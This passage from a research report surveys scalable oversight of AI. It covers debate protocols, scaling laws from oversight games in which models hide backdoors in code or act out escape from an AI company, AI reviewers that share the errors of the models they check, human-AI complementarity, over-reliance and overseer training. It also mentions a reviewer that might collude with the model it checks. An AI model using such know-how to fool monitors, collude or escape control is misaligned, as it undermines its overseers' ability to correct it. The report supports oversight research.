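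This protocol works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. Many long arguments are unstable. Suppose a conclusion depends on a thousand independent steps all holding. If each step is certain, so is the conclusion, but if each is 99.9 percent likely, the chance that they all hold falls to 37 percent. A judge would have to distinguish 99.9 percent from 100 percent at every step. So although the later protocols allow weaker overseers to judge more kinds of argument, a developer would still have to show that the argument about its own question is one of those kinds.

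### How large a step can overseers manage?

These theories describe what an ideal overseer could do. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how real AI overseers do as the models they oversee become stronger. They had language models play four games in two roles. The *Guard* is the overseer, and the *Houdini* tries to get past it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret enemy by discussion and vote.
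- In Debate, a judge decides between two debaters who defend opposite answers.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another looks for it.
- In Wargames, a model acts out an escape from a fictional AI company while another tries to stop it.

Each model received a rating for each role, based on the Elo system that chess players use. If *E_G* is the Guard's rating and *E_H* the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is:

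p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The Guard wins half its games against a Houdini with an equal rating, and one in eleven against a Houdini rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by votes on a public site where people choose the better of two models' answers. In their model of the results, very weak AIs can't play a game at all, then performance rises in a straight line with general ability and eventually levels off.

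The slope of this line differed between games and roles. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, general ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini. In Backdoor Code it helped the Houdini more, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely than those of weaker models to get past the Guard.

The paper also estimates how well oversight could work in a chain, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The chain succeeds only if every step does. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames, even with the best number of steps. Debate reached 51.7 percent, but a judge who flipped a coin would get 50. The chances generally fell as the gap widened.

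The formula also shows when it helps to increase capability in smaller steps. Suppose the final model is 600 points above the first trusted one in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point in either role. The Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability in the first case below, and no advantage in the second.

| Number of steps | Size of each step | Chance that all succeed, Guard has advantage | Chance that all succeed, no advantage |
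|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 points | 50% | 3% |
| 2 | 300 points | 72% | 2% |
| 3 | 200 points | 75% | 1% |
| 6 | 100 points | 72% | 0.2% |

Smaller steps help the Guard with the advantage because each check becomes easier, but beyond three steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh this benefit. Without an advantage, smaller steps only make failure more likely. A gradual pace is therefore useful mainly for work that is easier to check than to produce, and it can't make up for the lack of a good check.

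A regulator could use the same formula to limit how much stronger the next model may be. For a 95 percent chance of success, the Guard needs a lead of about 512 rating points. With the 600-point advantage in the example, the next model could be at most 88 points stronger. For a 99 percent chance, the Guard needs a lead of about 798 points, so the regulator could allow no increase until the overseers improved.

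Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if steps continue indefinitely and a single failure means losing control for good. If each step has a 5 percent chance of failure, the chance of keeping control falls below half after 14 steps. That takes between four and five years with a new model every four months, and about nine years with one every eight months, but the risk of losing control before reaching any given level of capability is the same. Delay reduces that risk only if overseers use the extra time to improve.

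These numbers are not a sound basis for a real speed limit. The games are much simpler than real oversight, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers told the models to deceive, so a model that learned deception during training might behave differently. The researchers measured single steps of oversight and calculated the results for chains of steps, but in reality one failure could make the next more likely. All the Guards were AI models, so the results don't show how far a human overseer can fall behind the AI and still oversee it.

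### Could AI do the overseeing?

The strongest case against tying AI's pace to human capacity is that AI overseers could take over most of the checking. They can read everything an agent writes, as Anthropic's automated code reviewer can, and they improve whenever the underlying models do. People would choose the goals and check the first, weakest overseer, and each overseer would then check the next. If general ability helps overseers more than the models they watch, as it did in three of the four games, oversight would become easier as both improved. Oversight capacity would then grow along with capability, so the tenfold yearly growth in capability would be no reason to slow down.

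This argument is persuasive when work can be checked reliably. There is little reason to slow AI down so that mathematicians can verify by hand what the Lean kernel has already verified. But the kernel follows fixed rules that people can examine, while an AI reviewer is a trained model whose reasons for approving something may be as hard to understand as the work itself. Someone still has to establish that the reviewer is competent and isn't helping the model it reviews. If another AI does this, that AI has to be checked in the same way.

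Early evidence suggests that AI reviewers share the weaknesses of the models they would check. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Shi and colleagues measured how much different judges' errors overlap, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they fail on the same questions. Two AI models from different companies scored 0.60, while human-model pairs scored 0.41. A second AI therefore shared more of the first model's errors than a person did, even though the people were no more accurate overall. Because of this overlap, agreement among ten AI reviewers may provide much less assurance than agreement among ten independent ones.

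Developers could use an older, weaker model as the overseer. It would be easier to trust than a newer one because it is less likely to be capable of sophisticated deception. But it would also be further behind the model it checks, and the results from the four games suggest that an overseer's chance of success falls as the gap in ability grows.

People can trust experts whose work they couldn't do. Patients rely on surgeons because surgeons are trained, have a track record and face consequences if they are negligent. An AI overseer could earn trust similarly, by finding faults people had planted in many test cases. People would then have to understand the tests rather than every piece of work the overseer reviews, so human capacity could grow much more slowly than AI capability.

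Human capacity to test overseers would still have to grow. To be 95 percent confident that an overseer misses fewer than one serious fault in a thousand, testers need it to catch the planted faults in about 3,000 cases in a row. If each case takes an hour to prepare, that is about a year and a half of one person's work, and a new overseer may need new tests because it could have learned to recognise the old ones. Testers can also plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. A more capable model may make other kinds, which an overseer could miss even after passing every test.

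## Do AI assistants make people better judges of AI?

AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors as the models they check, so a company might prefer to keep people as the judges and give them AI help. Researchers test this help by asking people to judge questions with known answers, some with an AI assistant and some without. In most tests, people with an assistant judge better than people without one, but worse than the AI alone. In a large test on safety tasks, the assisted people also caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

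### What a human judge can add

A person can improve on an AI's judgement without being as accurate as the AI. Suppose an AI marks a thousand exam answers and gets 900 right. A teacher who gets only 600 right could still correct all of the AI's mistakes, if her 600 include the hundred the AI got wrong and somebody knows when to use her mark instead of the AI's. A teacher who also gets 900 right adds nothing if she gets the same hundred wrong.

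Shi and colleagues measure this with two quantities. *Opportunity* (Ω) is the share of questions that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong, and *risk* (R) is the reverse. If H = 1 means that the person is right and A = 1 that the AI is right:

Ω = Pr(H = 1, A = 0)

R = Pr(H = 0, A = 1)

A router decides whose answer to use on each question. A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either judge had given it, so its accuracy would be:

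Pr(A = 1) + Ω

Its gain over the better of the two judges is the smaller of Ω and R. Complementarity means that the pair beats its better member. It requires a real router or a real conversation to capture some of this gain.

Shi and colleagues estimated these quantities on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions asked whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Others tested knowledge of different cultures. The study used 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. Three people answered each question without help, three others answered it with one kind of assistance, and another three with a second kind. Each group's most common answer counted as its answer.

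Without help, people answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65.3 percent correctly. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5 percent. A perfect router, which would choose the correct answer whenever either people or Sonnet had it, would therefore have scored 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 percent.

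People were right on only 36.7 percent of the questions Sonnet got wrong, since questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. If their mistakes had been unrelated to Sonnet's, they would have been right on 62.5 percent of those questions, and the opportunity would have been larger, at 21.7 points.

Shi and colleagues also picked tasks that left room for improvement. They looked for datasets on which a test model scored below 70 percent, and rejected a dataset that tested finding backdoors in code because the model already scored 95.8 percent. The 12.7 points therefore come from tasks that AI still does badly, and the opportunity in other kinds of oversight may be much smaller.

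### What happened when people had help

In one form of assistance, Sonnet suggested its three most likely answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, so that people wouldn't just pick the one it rated most likely. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones. It answered the ones it was confident about, left the rest to the person and combined all the answers into a final one for the person to review.

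People's overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5 percent to 61.7 with Sonnet's suggestions and to 64.5 with Gemini's subtasks. But it fell from 36.7 percent to 20.6 on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2 to 21.8 on those that Gemini got wrong. On the questions that the AI got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's.

For Sonnet, these rates work out as follows:

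| Outcome per 1,000 questions | People without help | People with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 498 | 546 |
| Only the people right | 127 | 71 |
| Only Sonnet right | 155 | 107 |
| Both wrong | 220 | 276 |

With suggestions, people offered 71 useful corrections per thousand questions instead of 127, and even a perfect router could then have reached only 72.4 percent. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed this, because with Gemini's subtasks it would have seen a two-point gain and concluded that its overseers were improving.

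People often failed to pick the right answer even when the AI had suggested it. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time on deceptive messages and 16 percent on users' preferences. Gemini's subtasks often left people little to do. On the cultural questions, for example, Gemini had already filled in 96 percent of the parts.

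In one example, a user had asked about research on the bad effects of music, and raters had to say which of two nearly identical replies the user had preferred. All three unassisted raters correctly chose the one that ended with a question about a film the user had watched. In its subtasks, Gemini found that the user's message didn't mention a film and marked the question as irrelevant or invented. All three raters who saw this chose the other reply. Neither the raters nor Gemini had access to the earlier conversation, where the film may well have come up.

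Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies during July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that participants were randomly assigned between the two. On the robot tasks, 11 people gave all the unassisted answers, while 43 people worked with Gemini's subtasks. If those 11 were unusually careful, part of the difference would be due to their carefulness rather than the lack of an assistant.

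A test that randomly assigned raters to the conditions would let researchers attribute any difference beyond chance to the help. It could also try each form of help with each model. Sonnet gave only suggestions and Gemini only subtasks, so researchers can't tell whether a difference between them comes from the method or the model.

An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a milder version of the same problem. People saw the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions where the model was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's 37.7. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those the model got wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from people adopting correct answers.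 Unlike Shi and colleagues, Xu and colleagues did not find that help made people worse at catching the model's errors, but it didn't clearly make them better either.

### Why the pair so often does worse than the AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

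The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, combining the two improved on both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

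Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. People did better with AI help than alone (*g* = 0.53), but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that second comparison. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work, so individual figures may contain errors.

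*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this pattern. In its model, people don't fully allow for how much of the AI's information they already have. An assisted person can then beat both the person and the AI alone only while the AI's ability lies between two thresholds:

useful as an adviser < AI ability < better left alone

A person advised by an AI does better than either would alone only when the AI's ability falls within a certain range. Below that range, people lose more by misusing the AI's advice than they gain from having it. Above it, they do more harm by misusing the advice than good by adding what they know. The range narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's.

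If this is right, an AI that keeps improving will eventually reach a point where a given overseer can no longer add to its accuracy. Slowing AI progress would delay that point. Overseers could also delay it by drawing on information the AI doesn't have, such as the results of tests it never saw.

It is also hard to make the mistakes of people and AI less alike. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that, on forecasting questions, current models don't meet the conditions for a gain from pairing them with people. Telling the models to make different mistakes from people had little effect.

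### The first experiments with AI help

Early results were more encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Experimenters choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model, and the experimenters compare those answers with the experts'. This imitates a future in which nobody is more expert than the AI, while still letting researchers grade the results.

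Participants chatted freely with an Anthropic model about exam questions, and about short stories that they had too little time to read:

| | People alone | Best result from the model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Short stories | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

People working with the model clearly did better than either did alone, even though the model was better than the people. But the results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one more person from each task because the experiment was designed for people who know less than the model. Those excluded had scored 84 and 89 percent without help. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which real overseers usually can't. They sometimes accepted false claims that the model made confidently. On the exam questions where the group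 was most certain, it was right only 81 percent of the time.

The participants worked much harder to test the model than the raters in the later studies could. Conversations about exam questions averaged about 11 turns. Participants asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, and restarted the conversation to see whether the model would repeat itself. When asking about the stories, they requested quotations they could look up.

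Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a more specialised assistant that OpenAI trained to find faults in computer code. Contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would score well.

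CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than contractors did, although half the contractors had at least five years' experience with the programming language and reviews typically took them about 50 minutes. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63 percent of cases. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated as flawless.

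When contractors started from a draft by CriticGPT, they often deleted its comments and less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so the people helped mainly by removing false alarms. This saves time for whoever fixes the code, but it doesn't help with bugs that CriticGPT misses.

### Judging a debate

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) also tested debate with human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using human debaters as a stand-in for future AI. Nineteen participants, most of them student debaters, argued over questions about science fiction stories. The judge couldn't read the story, only the arguments and short quotations. Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert defended one answer, which was wrong half the time.

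Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In consultancies, 52 percent of the judges' errors happened because the expert had obscured the evidence. In debates, 46 percent happened because the honest debater had missed a good argument or quotation. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled experts to make debate work better and consultancy worse. With GPT-4 as the expert, however, they found no difference between debate and consultancy.

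Khan and colleagues tested language models of different strengths in 2024. *Confirmation bias* reports that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. A more persuasive consultant can therefore lower oversight capacity even if the overseers are as able as before.

These comparisons may make debate look better than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that a consultant that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time is a worse adviser than an AI that gives the answer it thinks is right. It also notes that a 2024 study of mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains from debate than the experiments with hidden texts did. In those experiments, debaters can quote passages that the judge has never seen. If the judge already has all the evidence but can't follow it, debate may not help much.

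Later tests with human judges still favour debate over a single adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate between AIs, and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after advice from a single AI. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, which still left more than two in five answers wrong, and didn't improve after advice from a single AI. Weaker AI models failed to correct themselves when they acted as judges, so a company couldn't just replace the human judge with a weaker model.

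### Over-reliance and how to reduce it

People over-rely on an AI when they follow its wrong advice on questions they would have got right alone, and under-rely on it when they ignore its correct advice. An interface that reduces one problem often makes the other worse, because making people trust the AI more also makes them trust its mistakes more.

Over-reliance also affects how companies measure their models. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions. Those who saw an AI's suggestions moved their labels towards the AI's and felt more confident, but worked no faster. Grading a model against these assisted labels raised its score on some categories by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A company that tests a model against AI-assisted labels could therefore greatly overrate the model.

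Paying people for good results may not solve the problem. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) offered people correcting an AI's labels extra money if they were among the best performers, but this made no meaningful difference. People who viewed AI less favourably missed fewer of its errors and were more accurate overall.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) looked for an interface that would help people when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. Participants checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Ten separate groups checked sentences where the assistant was unsure, and saw different parts of its output or none of it.

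People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were about 85 percent accurate when the AI was right but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. The best version showed only the search results and quotations. It raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where the AI's hidden verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0 percent instead of 61.5, a difference too small to count as a gain. People could still use good evidence from which the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion. Showing two opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed accuracy. Once people had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

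Interfaces can also ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this on safety tasks because earlier research outside AI oversight found that it reduces over-reliance. A person who has already committed to an answer has to notice any disagreement with the AI.

Feedback may help too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. When people saw the AI's explanations and also learned whether each answer had been right, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse than the better one alone. This comparison is between different studies, not randomly assigned groups, but feedback could partly explain the good results of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants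 received it after every question.

### Deciding when to ask a person

Companies could avoid some over-reliance by collecting human and AI answers separately and choosing between them. The usual method is to accept the AI's answer when it is confident and ask people when it isn't. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences. The AI alone was right on 87.7 percent of them, and a majority vote of unassisted people was right on 80.6 percent. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3 percent and the AI on 60.5 percent. Using the people's answers for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, and giving these people the quotations raised it to 91.3 percent.

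The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. In that study it generally was, but in others its confidence was a poor guide. When Xu and colleagues tested the method on 952 questions of several kinds, it scored 69.3 percent, only 0.4 points higher than the AI alone. Their study was too small to show whether this gain was real. On questions about deception, the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

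Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, models, forms of assistance and confidence measures. They picked the best router for each combination after seeing the results, which should make the routers look better than they are. Even so, the selected routers scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. On the datasets about robot safety, deception and sabotage, two quite different kinds of router both missed the same 59 percent or so of the useful human corrections. On the other five datasets, the share that both missed was only 3 or 4 percent.

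### What help adds for different kinds of work

The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Form of help | Change in people's accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness questions | Suggestions or subtasks | More than +30 points | Shi and colleagues |
| Questions about long texts | Subtasks | +25 points | Xu and colleagues |
| Checking facts the AI is unsure of | Web quotations only | +4 points | Jain and colleagues |
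| Detecting deception | Subtasks | 0 points | Xu and colleagues |
| Detecting deceptive messages | Suggestions | −6 points | Shi and colleagues |
| Rejecting unsafe robot plans | Subtasks | −5 points | Shi and colleagues |
| Rejecting unsafe robot plans | Suggestions | −8 points | Shi and colleagues |
| Factual questions | Suggestions from an AI without web access | −26 points | Shi and colleagues |

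The figures from Xu and colleagues are rough because they come from small sets of questions on which the model was unsure. Nearly all the raters in the table were members of the public. Specialists may know better when to overrule an AI, but the contractors who reviewed code with CriticGPT were experienced programmers, and with its help they caught no more bugs than it did alone.

AI help works best when it points people to something they can check themselves, such as a passage in a long text or a faulty line of code. It works badly when people have to notice something the AI missed. In the deception tests by Xu and colleagues, the model divided a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening. None of the questions was about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so the people answering them never considered it.

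AI can already increase people's capacity for fact-checking considerably. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unassisted people checked about 25 sentences an hour across the whole set, and people with quotations checked about 15 of the harder ones an hour. At those rates, checking all 1,918 sentences once would take 76 hours, while checking only the 280 uncertain ones takes 19, about a quarter of the time, with better accuracy than the AI alone. But if tools have to become 5.6 times as effective every year, as in the earlier calculation, a single fourfold gain would be enough for only about ten months.

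The saving also leaves many errors unchecked. The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, but only about 111 of those were among the uncertain ones, so more than half of its errors never reached a person. This may be acceptable for ordinary factual slips, but not if the model is confidently hiding something.

On some safety judgements, people are still most useful without AI help. In one group of robot tasks, unassisted people correctly refused 48 dangerous requests that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet caught only two that people missed. People also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted. Current assistants and routers tend to lose these human corrections, so a company that needs more capacity for this kind of work still has to find more people or train the ones it has.

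## Can people be trained fast enough with AI's help?

On some safety judgements, AI assistants make people miss more of the AI's mistakes, so a company needs overseers who can judge well by themselves. AI could still help to train them, but people who do well with an AI's help may not have learned to do the task alone. The only way to find out is to test them without it, so researchers who study training let some people work with an AI, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it.

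People have learned a good deal when AI made them practise more, but when it did the practice for them, they often learned less than they would have without it. Qualifying as an inspector in an established field also takes years, far longer than an hour-long lesson.

### Learning from a stronger player

Chess and Go players have been studying with machines that outplay them for longer than almost anyone else. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs followed by 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a strong Go program, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the best move available. Professionals'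 decisions improved little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory and clearly got better afterwards.

Professionals apparently became better at judging positions they couldn't look up, rather than just memorising the programs' moves. About 60 percent of their moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves improved too. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet play also improved between moves 21 and 50. The first new move in a game used to be 0.61 points worse than other moves on the study's quality index, but after 2016–17 it was only 0.09 points worse.

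All professionals got access to AI at about the same time, so Shin and colleagues could not compare them with a group that lacked it. Something else could have improved play, but it would have had to start at about the same time. The study also covers only the first 60 moves of each game.

Chess gives stronger evidence that training with computers causes people to improve, because chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compared players in the two regions, using data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 Elo points. Western players pulled ahead while only they had the machines, and the difference disappeared once Soviet players got them too.

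A lead of 11 points raises a player's chance of winning from 50 percent to 51.6 percent. The effect on people who trained with a computer was probably larger, because the study recorded only whether players lived in a region where computers were on sale. Over the same decades, the computers improved from amateur level to above grandmaster level.

Only players weaker than the best available computer benefited. Those with few tournaments nearby gained the most, which suggests that the computers helped mainly by replacing scarce human opponents. But players with access to computers were worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders, perhaps because the computers rarely blundered. An overseer's job is to notice blunders, and a tutor that almost never makes them gives little practice at it.

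Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach experts ideas that people might not have yet. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal calculations for patterns that led to a particular plan. They kept patterns that human games didn't seem to contain and that another AI could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's answers and solved new puzzles of the same kinds. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

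| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's answers | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Some of the ideas went against ordinary chess teaching. In one position AlphaZero planned to open up the side of the board where its own king stood, and a grandmaster called the key pawn move "not natural". But Schut and colleagues don't describe a control group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing the answers, so the scores may have risen just because the second set was easier. There were also so few puzzles that the fourth player's gain was one extra correct answer.

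### Why games are an easy case

A Go player finds out within hours who won. The rules stay the same, so an idea learned in 2017 is still good in 2021, and a Go program can suggest a strong move in any position. An overseer who approves a change to a model's training may not find out for months, if ever, whether it was a mistake, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

The studies also used the machines for grading, scoring Go moves with KataGo and counting a puzzle answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. "Better" therefore partly meant "more like the machine", which is reasonable in a game the machine wins. But an overseer who learned to agree with an AI more often would also do well on such a test, and could be worse at catching the AI's errors. The chess ratings don't have this problem because they come from games between people.

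The players were also unusually dedicated. Professionals and grandmasters have studied one game since childhood, and their income depends on getting better at it. A company can't expect the same from engineers it trains to review AI work.

### AI tutors

Learning to oversee AI is probably more like taking a technical course than like playing Go. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI tutor with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student took one lesson with the tutor and another in a class where students solved problems together and the teacher gave feedback. The researchers randomized the order so they could attribute the difference in results to the teaching method.

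Students learned more with the AI tutor, and typically spent 49 minutes on a lesson that took an hour in class. Shimabukuro (2025) gives the advantage as 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of 77 to 90 percent of the class. But students took the test right after each lesson, so the results don't show what they remembered months later.

The tutor's design probably matters a lot. It used the same exercises and feedback notes as the class. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which gives the answer to anyone who asks, it had instructions to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer, according to KQED.

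Trials in other subjects have found smaller gains. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a meta-analysis published in June 2026, pooled four studies of simulated surgery, three of them randomised, with 268 participants in total. Experts rated the skills of students taught by AI 0.20 points higher than those of students taught by experts, but the true difference could be close to zero and the certainty of the evidence is low. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, 22 of the 23 students taught by AI said they would rather learn from both an AI and an expert.

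Even an AI tutor that only matches a human expert would be valuable, since a company could run thousands of copies. This advantage shrinks if people have to supervise each copy. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a randomised trial with 165 pupils in which a human tutor approved or edited each of the AI's replies. The AI's help improved the pupils' results, but the number of pupils who could be taught still depended on the number of human tutors.

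AI tools that aren't tutors can also leave people with lasting skills. In April 2026, four law professors at the University of Minnesota published a randomised trial of about 100 students, according to Midwest Frontier AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI to pull together legal materials did better than the others even after the AI was gone, although the professors had expected them to struggle to apply the rules without it.

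### When AI does the practice

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a large high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that randomly assigned classes to practice mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints but not answers, or without AI. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes and ran over four 90-minute sessions. All the students then took a test without AI.

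KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives these results, compared with students who had no AI:

| Kind of help | Practice problems solved | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave only hints | 127% more | about the same |

The hints prevented the harm, but they didn't help students learn more. A company that judged a training course by its reviewers' practice scores could see those scores more than double even though the reviewers had learned nothing extra.

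In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied skills closer to an overseer's. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors in code, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code.

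The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or 0.74 standard deviations. Its average member scored below roughly 77 percent of those who had worked without AI. The largest gap was on finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them this skill. The AI group also saved little time. Anthropic reports averages of about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

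How people used the assistant seemed to matter as much as whether they had it:

| What people did with the assistant | Number of people | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 24% |

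These groups are tiny, and people chose how they worked, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers. In two pilot studies, 35 and 25 percent of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and watched screen recordings to make sure people followed the rules.

AI help can also make people less willing to keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu (2026) ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but once it was gone they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Liu suggests that they had come to expect immediate answers. Oversight often requires patience, as it did when Epoch AI's staff read through transcripts to find the repeated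 training runs.

### Experts can lose skill too

Some doctors use an AI during colonoscopy that points out possible growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without the AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that the share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. If the patients were similar in both periods, the doctors missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

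Budzyń and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so they can't rule out other causes, such as a heavier workload or different patients. But the doctors were experienced specialists, and their job is much like an overseer's because both involve searching a large amount of normal material for a rare fault. If AI caused the decline, it did so in only about three months.

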